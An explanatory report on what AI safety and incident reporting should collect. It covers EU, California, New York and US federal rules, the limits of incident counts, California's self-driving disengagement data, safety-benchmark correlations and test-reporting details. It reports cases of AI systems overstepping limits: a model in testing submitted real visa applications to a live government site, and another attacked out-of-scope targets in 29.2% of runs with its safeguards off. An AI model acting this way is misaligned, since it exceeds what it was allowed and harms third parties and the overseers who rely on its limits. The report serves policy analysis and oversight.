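# What Data on AI Capabilities and Developers' Safety Practices Incident and Safety Reporting Should Collect

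## Who has to report on AI risks, to whom, and in which documents

In AI safety reporting, companies that build advanced AI systems tell governments, and sometimes the public, what those systems can do, what the company does about the risks, and what has gone wrong. Most of this knowledge is held by a few firms that train the most advanced general-purpose models. They are usually called frontier developers, though each law defines the group in its own way. Governments that want to regulate these firms may lock in measures that do not work if they write rules too early, but they leave people exposed if they write them too late. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma. Reporting duties produce evidence while the debate over stronger rules continues.

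### Three kinds of record

In October 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department during testing. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a government form, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems. A full account of this episode would draw on three kinds of record.

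A capability measurement shows what a system can do under stated conditions when testers try to get it to perform a task. Here it might be the share of practice forms that the model completes correctly. The figure means little without the checkpoint (the saved version of the model tested), the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions) and the elicitation (how hard the testers worked, through prompting, extra training or computing budget, to bring out the model's full ability). Reports should cover propensity alongside capability. Propensity is how often the system does a given thing unprompted. A model that can find a live government website might go there in one test run in ten thousand or in half of them, and its capability score would be the same.

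A safety-practice record covers anything the developer does to find, reduce or respond to risk, including testing, security, monitoring and decisions to delay a release. In the visa case, the obvious entry is whether Anthropic had cut the test machine off from live websites. Such a block is a safeguard, a measure that stops or limits harmful behaviour or use. Large developers also publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and manage severe risks.

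An incident report describes what happened, such as one application in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Whether this counts as an incident depends on the definition. In the narrow sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure led to harm. Some definitions also include events that could have led to harm. These include near misses, which did no harm because of luck or a working safeguard. The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident" and California uses "critical safety incident", each with its own list of qualifying events. An incident count also needs a denominator, called its exposure, which is the amount of use behind the count (runs, users, hours, permissions), because twenty stray applications in a hundred test runs would be a very different finding from twenty in a million.

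### The documents that Europe and the states require

As of December 2026 the main documents are these.

| Document | Who files it | Who receives it | When | Public? | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Safety and Security Framework | Signatories of the Code of Practice whose models carry systemic risk | AI Office | On adoption and after updates | Summary, where necessary | Safety practice |
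| EU: Model Report | The same signatories | AI Office | Before a model goes on the market, then kept current | Summary, where necessary | Capability and safety practice |
| EU: serious-incident report | The same signatories | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Without undue delay | No general duty to publish | Incidents, with corrective measures |
| California: frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | Safety practice |
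| California: transparency report | Frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions | Product facts; from large developers, also summaries of capability and safety practice |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No | Capability and safety practice, in summary |
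| California: critical-safety-incident report | Frontier developers; members of the public may also file | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, sooner if lives are at risk | No; yearly aggregate from 2027 | Incidents |
| New York: RAISE Act filings | Developers that the act covers | New York State | Act takes effect 1 January 2027 | Not yet in effect | Safety practice and incidents |

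In the European Union, Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set the obligations, and the *Code of Practice* (2025) gives the details. The code is issued by the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the act, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", the act's category for the most capable general-purpose models.

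The Model Report is the fullest of the European documents. It must describe the model, the company's risk assessment and its mitigations, and the AI Office must receive it before the model goes on the market. One report may cover several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others, and smaller companies may give less detail. A separate transparency chapter requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. Companies keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market, which should help anyone who later needs to know what a model was like at the time of an incident.

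The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses training compute and revenue to define who it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

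The framework under SB 53 covers ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Because the framework is a plan, it does not on its own show what the company did. The statute partly addresses this by making the plan binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

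The transparency report comes only slightly closer to measurement. Its basic part lists the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. Companies can put the required information in a system card, the long technical document that many already publish with a new model. The statute does not require them to publish test scores, or the harness and elicitation behind those scores, so two compliant reports can be impossible to compare.

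SB 53 also treats a company's internal use of a model differently from its release. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so using a model only inside the company triggers no transparency report. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test with a model that the company had not released. For internal use, SB 53 instead requires a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk, and neither the EU documents in the table nor the transparency report has an equivalent schedule for unreleased models. However, the company can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by writing to the state, and the statute sets no minimum content for the summary.

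Developers submit these summaries and their incident reports through a confidential portal, described on the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Both are exempt from the state's public-records law. Cal OES must also produce an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but only from 1 January 2027, so researchers cannot yet look up how many critical safety incidents developers have reported to California.

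In the EU, developers give the AI Office a full Model Report and the public at most a summary. In California, they publish the main documents on a released model, and the law does not provide for routinely sending the state a fuller version. A California developer that redacts trade secrets or security details must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the original text for five years.

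New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state settled the final terms in 2026, but the New York State Senate still hosts an earlier version from 2025, built around a "safety and security protocol" and a category of "safety incident". Ziosi and colleagues count New York's law, and one in Illinois, among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

### The federal position

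The United States has no federal statute that requires AI developers to report incidents, though general rules cover some cases. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, point out that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, that all 50 states have data-breach laws, and that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for misrepresenting the safety of its product. But a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test, with no data breach and no injured customer, may have no clear duty to tell the public.

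The White House has tried to fill the gap by declaring that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. The declaration came from the Super Intelligence Force, within days of its creation. President Trump announced this task force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its head. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the task force is also reviewing how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures. Its recommendations are due within 120 days (by 1 February 2027).

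It is unclear what that statement obliges anyone to do. The task force called disclosure a national security duty and not a voluntary step, yet UA.News, relaying an Axios report, found no mechanism for checking compliance and no sanction for ignoring it. On 17 October Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). It would have less reason to consider this if the October statement already bound the companies. It is safer to read the statement as a strong political demand on firms that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House a few weeks earlier.

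Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents to federal officials. A day later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The practices include channels for reporting incidents and near misses to those agencies.

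Federal access to capability data is also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of 10 November that would make such reviews compulsory and put the NSA in charge of them.

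Two pending bills deal with incident reports more directly. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. It would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, and the Secretary would decide by regulation which models and companies the duty covers. Its list of "reportable activity" is unusual because it includes capabilities as well as events such as the theft of model weights. Developers would have to report, for instance, an ability that could materially speed up cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The reports would stay confidential, and governments could not use them to regulate the company that filed them, except to enforce the reporting duty or to respond to a danger.

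The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is broader. It would set duties according to a developer's size, including published model information, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that companies would have 72 hours to file them and that the bill would create the first federal register of large frontier developers, which would be open to the public.

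As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This provision, which is now in dispute, would put the Californian and New York documents in doubt. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws where they are more protective than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast had seen no bill text a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that her version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on by 1 December. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security instead of Commerce.

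None of these bills looks close to passage. Any that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and the president will be a Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

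Federal standards could substitute for California's incident-reporting rules without an act of Congress, though. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. California can then enforce that document against developers that choose to follow it instead of the state rules, even if it is voluntary guidance at the federal level.

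## Why capability data and safety-practice data need separate records

Governments collect reports on AI to make decisions, and different decisions need different data. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting three goals: to make governments, developers and outside experts aware of risks, to push developers towards better safety practices, and to let policymakers see enough of the technology to respond to it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and distinguishes between learning from past events and holding someone responsible for them. In practice, these goals reduce to four decisions.

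| Decision | Question to answer | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn others | Could this happen elsewhere? | What the system did, and with which model and tools |
| Fix a fault | What failed, and in what order? | Logs, settings, and the safeguards in place at the time |
| Set rules | How often does this happen, and is it becoming more common? | Counts under a stable definition, with exposure |
| Judge a company | Did it take the care that its model called for? | What the model could do and, separately, what the company did |

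Warning others and fixing a fault don't require statistics. One good account of the visa applications would be enough to warn other developers. Setting rules and judging companies are harder because both involve comparisons between companies or years. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should start with the claim they want to make and then work out what evidence would support it. It describes starting with whatever data is available as the recurring mistake. For AI risks, that data will often be a count of incidents.

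### What goes into an incident count

Several things have to happen before an incident reaches a regulator. Somebody runs the system. In a small share of runs it attempts something harmful, either because a user asked for it or unprompted. The developer's safeguards stop some of those attempts. The developer notices some of the attempts that got through, and reports some of the ones it noticed. So:

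Expected reports = exposure × rate of harmful attempts per run × share not stopped × share detected × share reported

Take two invented developers with 10 million runs each.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts | 100 (1 run in 100,000) | 1,000 (1 run in 10,000) |
| Stopped by safeguards | 90 (90%) | 980 (98%) |
| Got through | 10 | 20 |
| Detected | 5 (half) | 5 (a quarter) |
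| Reported | 4 (80%) | 4 (80%) |

Developers A and B each file four reports. Knowing the number of runs doesn't help the regulator tell them apart, since both have 0.4 reports per million runs. Yet B's model attempts harm ten times as often as A's, and twice as many of its attempts get past the safeguards. B's safeguards are much better, letting through 2% of attempts compared with 10% for A's, but its monitoring is much worse.

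Better safeguards and better monitoring would move B's report count in opposite directions. If B's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, its reports would fall from four to two. If B instead improved its monitoring until it caught half of what got through, its reports would rise to eight, and B would look twice as bad as A because it had improved its monitoring. Collecting stopped attempts as well would not fix this. A would then report 90 stopped attempts and B 980, so the company with the better safeguards would look about eleven times worse.

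Counts this small also vary by chance. If incidents happen independently, a company that averages four reports a year will file between one and eight in about 96% of years (the count follows a Poisson distribution). A rise from two reports to six may therefore be due to chance alone. Real counts probably vary more, because a single fault can cause many incidents, as seems likely with the 20 visa applications.

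The formula also counts every incident as one report, whether it is a stray form or a stolen set of model weights. The damage an attempt can do depends heavily on the model's capability, which the formula leaves out.

To interpret a count, a regulator needs other sources of information about each factor behind it. The regulator can get exposure from usage logs. The rate of attempts depends partly on the model's propensity and partly on its users. A developer that sells mainly to penetration testers will see more attempted break-ins than one that sells to accountants, even with the same model. Only a test of the model under fixed conditions can separate the two influences. The shares stopped, detected and reported depend mostly on what the developer does.

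The share of events that get reported is especially hard to measure, because unreported events leave no reports to count. Aviation has an estimate for at least one kind of event, collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Wei and Heim cite a study by Dolbeer (2015), which estimated that 91% of these collisions reach the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff file 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% filed by others. When independent lists of events overlap like this, analysts can compare them to estimate how many events both lists missed. An AI developer is often the only party that holds the logs, so analysts often have no second list to compare.

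### California's self-driving cars

California collected a number with these faults for more than ten years. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report crashes, and to report their miles and "disengagements" every year. A disengagement happened when the self-driving technology failed and switched off, or when the test driver took over for safety. Dividing miles by disengagements gave each company a figure that looked like a safety score.

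Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) quotes the developer Waymo as denying that the metric gave relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Kyle Vogt, a founder of its rival Cruise, called the report "woefully inadequate" for most uses beyond the DMV's own. Both firms had an obvious interest in avoiding a public ranking, although Cruise had just improved by 134% on the measure it criticized.

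Their complaint had merit, because the figure depended on how cautious the test driver was. Companies tell their test drivers to take over when in doubt, and 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* points out that nobody should want drivers to hesitate to do so because of a government report. A company with a good car and nervous drivers could report the same figure as one whose car was poor but whose drivers were relaxed.

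Companies also counted disengagements differently. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) says the state had not defined the reporting duty precisely enough to get uniform reports. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some manufacturers left out takeovers they judged unnecessary. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and disregarded the cases where nothing bad followed. This method is probably better, but a company that adopts it will report fewer disengagements even if its cars have not changed.

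No one knew how to convert disengagement rates into a measure of danger, either. The manufacturer with the best rate in 2019 recorded 76 disengagements per million miles, while ordinary American cars had about 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* puts the two figures side by side, but they do not show whether autonomous or ordinary cars were safer, since no fixed share of disengagements would have ended in a crash. Lin and colleagues call this a construct mismatch, meaning that the event people count is not the quality they want to know about.

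The reports also left out a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) explains that they excluded driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. Companies no longer had to report disengagements once a car moved from testing to carrying the public in commercial service. Waymo, which has a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

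Crashes are closer to what people care about, but crash counts also have gaps. Companies report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, and filed 927 reports in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Lin and colleagues note that early reports in this federal data may be incomplete or unverified, several reports may describe one crash, some companies find out about their crashes more easily than others, and the data includes no mileage. Severe crashes are also so rare that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety.

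The better studies also account for miles driven. Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin and colleagues use this study to illustrate an awkward trade-off, since the analysis was possible only with data from the operator, which has a stake in the result. They conclude that operators should publish their definitions and methods and that outsiders should repeat the work where they can, not that regulators should ignore such studies.

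How much a crash report reveals also depends on the company's candour. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the person, stopped, then moved off again and dragged them 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. If the claims are true, Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging, which was the worst part.

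On 28 April 2026 the state adopted new rules, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. They abolish disengagement reports. In their place, companies must report:

- failures of the driving system that cause a test driver to take over
- "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
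- hard braking during tests, meaning a loss of at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more
- miles travelled
- crashes, in the federal format, whether the car is in testing or in service

All of these except hard braking also apply to cars in commercial service. The immobilization reports fill a particularly large gap, because the DMV had previously learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transport authority argued in 2023 that emergency calls captured only a fraction of the stops, because many happened late at night when few people were around to notice.

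The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old duty had covered precautionary and routine takeovers, and that the department wanted data on "actual performance issues rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices". The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* acknowledges that companies had asked for this change to avoid reporting routine events, so the rule also suits them.

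The new measures differ in how much they depend on the company's judgment. Hard braking has a physical definition, so a car's sensors can detect it. A "system failure" still requires somebody to decide whether the driver took over because the software had failed or just to be careful, and a company that thinks well of its software may lean toward calling the takeover precautionary. The department also lost some information, since precautionary takeovers revealed a little about how carefully a company tested. A regulator could keep that information by recording it as data about the company rather than its software.

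### A test for sorting the data

The DMV's reasoning suggests a way to sort the items in an AI report: check whether each would change if only the model changed, and whether it would change if only the company's conduct changed. An item that depends only on the model belongs in the record of the system, with its capability and propensity, while an item that depends only on the company's conduct belongs in the safety-practice record. An item that depends on both, such as an incident count, needs to be split or labeled with both the model and the practices behind it. This method assumes fixed test conditions, since a company can raise a capability score just by trying harder to elicit the capability.

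Training a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify. Kolt and colleagues give alignment techniques, which developers use to make models behave as intended, as their example of something that is both a capability and a mitigation. But this training changes the model's weights, so it produces a different model. The company's decision to train goes in the practice record, and the new model's refusal rate goes in the system record.

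#### Tests with safeguards on or off

Testing a model without external safeguards, such as filters and monitors, measures the model alone, while testing it with them measures the model and safeguards together. The combined result can mislead on its own. Suppose that with safeguards on, one harmful attempt per million runs gets through at developer A and two per million at developer B. The developers look nearly alike, but without safeguards the figures are 10 and 100 per million.

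That tenfold gap matters whenever the safeguards are missing, such as when a thief steals the weights or when a trusted customer or the company's own staff use the model without filters. A report should therefore give both results. Their ratio is also the best available measure of what the safeguards achieve.

#### Safety benchmarks that measure general ability

A benchmark is a standard test that many developers run on their models, and some benchmarks are presented as measures of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether a good score on one of these is evidence of careful work by the company, as it appears to be.

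They collected the scores of 26 chat models of the time, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single dimension along which the models' scores differed most. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks meant a safer model. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 100% if the rankings matched exactly and −100% if one reversed the other.

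| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
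| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could improve its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a bigger model, so these scores belong in the record of the system by the sorting test. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as safety progress. They criticize Google DeepMind for citing one part of a bias benchmark as a safety metric when that part's correlation with capability was 76.8%.

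The negative figures are just as important for reporting. More capable models had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and they flattered users more, so a company's results on these tests may get worse from one model to the next even if its safety work has not slackened.

A safety benchmark could correlate with capability even if it did measure safety, because companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety work. Ren and colleagues partly address this by testing base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns them into chat assistants. Among those models, TruthfulQA still had a 69.7% correlation with capability. The models they tested are long out of date, and the correlations can change. ANLI, a reasoning test made of questions that fooled earlier models, may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its correlation with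 capability was 81.5%. A regulator that wants to use a safety benchmark would therefore have to repeat the calculation with current models. Lin and colleagues have since extended the argument to data from systems in use, where a company's monitoring and reporting also affect the numbers.

Sometimes it is possible to repair a mixed measure by splitting it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score is a popular measure of this in which lower is better. If a model states confidence c and is actually right with frequency p, the score averages

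(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time, but the first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the square root of the calibration term, the correlation dropped to 20.1%.

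#### Anthropic's index of research led by Claude

Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads. The index appears to measure capability, and a rapid rise would be worrying because it is relevant to how soon AI systems could improve themselves with little human help.

The index could double in six months because Claude became better at research. It could also double because Anthropic gave the same model wider permissions, dropped a review step, or shifted its work towards projects that suit AI. Since the index depends on both the model's capabilities and the company's conduct, it can't go into the capability record by itself.

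A measure of how much a company relies on its own model is still worth collecting, because it is important for understanding internal deployment. To interpret a rise in that measure, a regulator would also want the model's scores over time on a fixed set of research tasks, which would show whether its ability had changed, and a dated record of what the model may do without human approval. If the scores have barely moved and the permissions have widened, the rise comes from a management decision.

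### Reading the two records together

An obvious objection to separate records is that risk depends on capabilities and safety practices together. A company whose model can't write working malware adds little risk by having no malware filter, but the same omission could be reckless with a highly capable model. Anyone who read only one of the records would misjudge one of these companies, so separating the data may seem pointless.

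Kolt and colleagues divide the data into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. They concede that the categories overlap, and give examples instead of a precise boundary. The categories are meant to determine who may see what, rather than to separate capabilities from safety practices. Only governments would receive the commercially sensitive details of development, while governments, other developers and independent experts would all see the risks and mitigations. Evidence of a dangerous capability therefore falls in the same category as a record of past incidents. That is sensible for confidentiality, but an analyst who wants to compare companies would have to sort the material again.

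A deeper problem with separation is that even a safeguard's success rate depends partly on the model, not just on the company's practices. Suppose developer B releases a new model that is better at disguising what it is doing. B hasn't changed its safeguards or its other practices, but the safeguards now stop 95% of attempts instead of 98%. Of every 1,000 attempts, 50 now get through, up from 20.

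This is a good argument against treating "98% stopped" as a permanent achievement of B's, but not for merging the records. B can file the design and settings of its safeguards under safety practice, and the model's behaviour without them under the system. The 98% comes from testing the model and safeguards together, so its entry should name the checkpoint and the safeguard version, and should expire when either changes. A single merged risk rating would show a regulator only that B had become riskier. Separate entries would show that the model changed and the safeguards did not keep up, so the regulator would know what to ask B to fix.

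Recording the two kinds of data separately but interpreting them together answers the objection. This requires developers to label their results more carefully, and regulators to have staff who can interpret the separate records together. Kolt and colleagues worry that even under their simpler scheme, developers may lack the resources to document what is required, and the bodies receiving the reports may lack the capacity to analyse them.

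Separate records also make it easier to be fair to companies that test thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A merged rating would strengthen that deterrent, since the company that looked hardest for dangerous capabilities would find the most and get the worst rating. With separate records, a regulator can treat a high capability score as a reason to require stronger safeguards, and blame the company for a missing or weak test.

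Companies would still have some incentive to ignore problems, because stronger safeguards cost money. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability arising from their own reports, penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting, and using independent auditors to catch it. Wei and Heim would go further and consider separate reporting systems for learning and for accountability. Systems that serve both aims are rare in the industries they studied, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

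## What to record about what a system can do

The record of a system consists mostly of test results, and a result is hard to use without a description of the test. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. News outlets compared this with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two models had used different software to play the games, and that TNW had itself published the same comparison. With the software that Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%.

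That is still eight times Sol's score, so the comparison was wrong only about the size of the change, not its direction. Readers could catch most errors like this one if they had twelve facts about a test: the exact model and checkpoint, the task set and its version, the harness, the elicitation and computing budget, whether safeguards were on, the number of runs, the uncertainty, the human baseline, how cheating was treated, any signs that the model recognised the test, who ran it, and the date.

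### The model and the tasks

A model's name often doesn't identify the exact version. When the research non-profit METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. The two share a name but might respond very differently to a request for malware.

Developers also keep changing models after release. The comparison scores for older models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) may come from later versions of those models, and OpenAI warns that they can differ from the scores it published at launch. A reader who finds two different scores for a model such as Sol needs to know which checkpoint each score is for to tell whether the model or the test changed.

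Reports should identify the task set just as precisely. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI could rule out contamination as the explanation only because it ran the second test. An entry reading "ExploitBench, 100%" would not show which of the two sets the model was tested on.

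Sometimes the testers make a mistake. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected its scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the test. The card has a dated change log, which every record of this kind should copy. (Benchmarks themselves also go through revisions and retirements.)

### The harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

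| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different settings, so comparing them slightly misstates the effect of the harness. With both at maximum effort, Astra scores 35.9 points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. The harness matters more than the reasoning does, since Astra scores higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also cost less to run at every setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores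 on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with the earlier model.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they have different uses. A common harness allows fair comparison across companies and years. The higher score is the relevant one for deciding what safeguards a model needs, because people who want to misuse the model have no reason to choose the weaker harness.

### Effort and computing budget

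Much of the evidence on computing budgets comes in the form of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. It is not the time for which the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses. Testers give the model many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures, typically of this form:

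P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the probability of success is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some testers use an 80% horizon instead, which is always shorter. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, so a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

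The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured 80% horizons on its cyber tasks with different budgets of tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the most advanced models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first, and a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

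The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. AISI had estimated, using a budget of 2.5 million tokens, that horizons on these tasks double every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million. A government that tests with too small a budget could therefore underestimate both the current risk and how fast it is growing.

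AISI's remedy is to report a curve of scores against budgets. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) accepts a single raw score where a larger budget makes little difference, as on HealthBench, where AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget. A workable rule would require scores at two or more budgets and a statement of whether the score was still rising at the largest. If it was, the result is a lower bound. Elicitation also includes the prompts, the tools and any extra training, and an evaluator who tried only one prompt should say so.

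### Safeguards on or off

On 28 September 2026 AISI published a test of how often OpenAI's models attack targets they have no permission to touch. It ran the test in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block attack activity) switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

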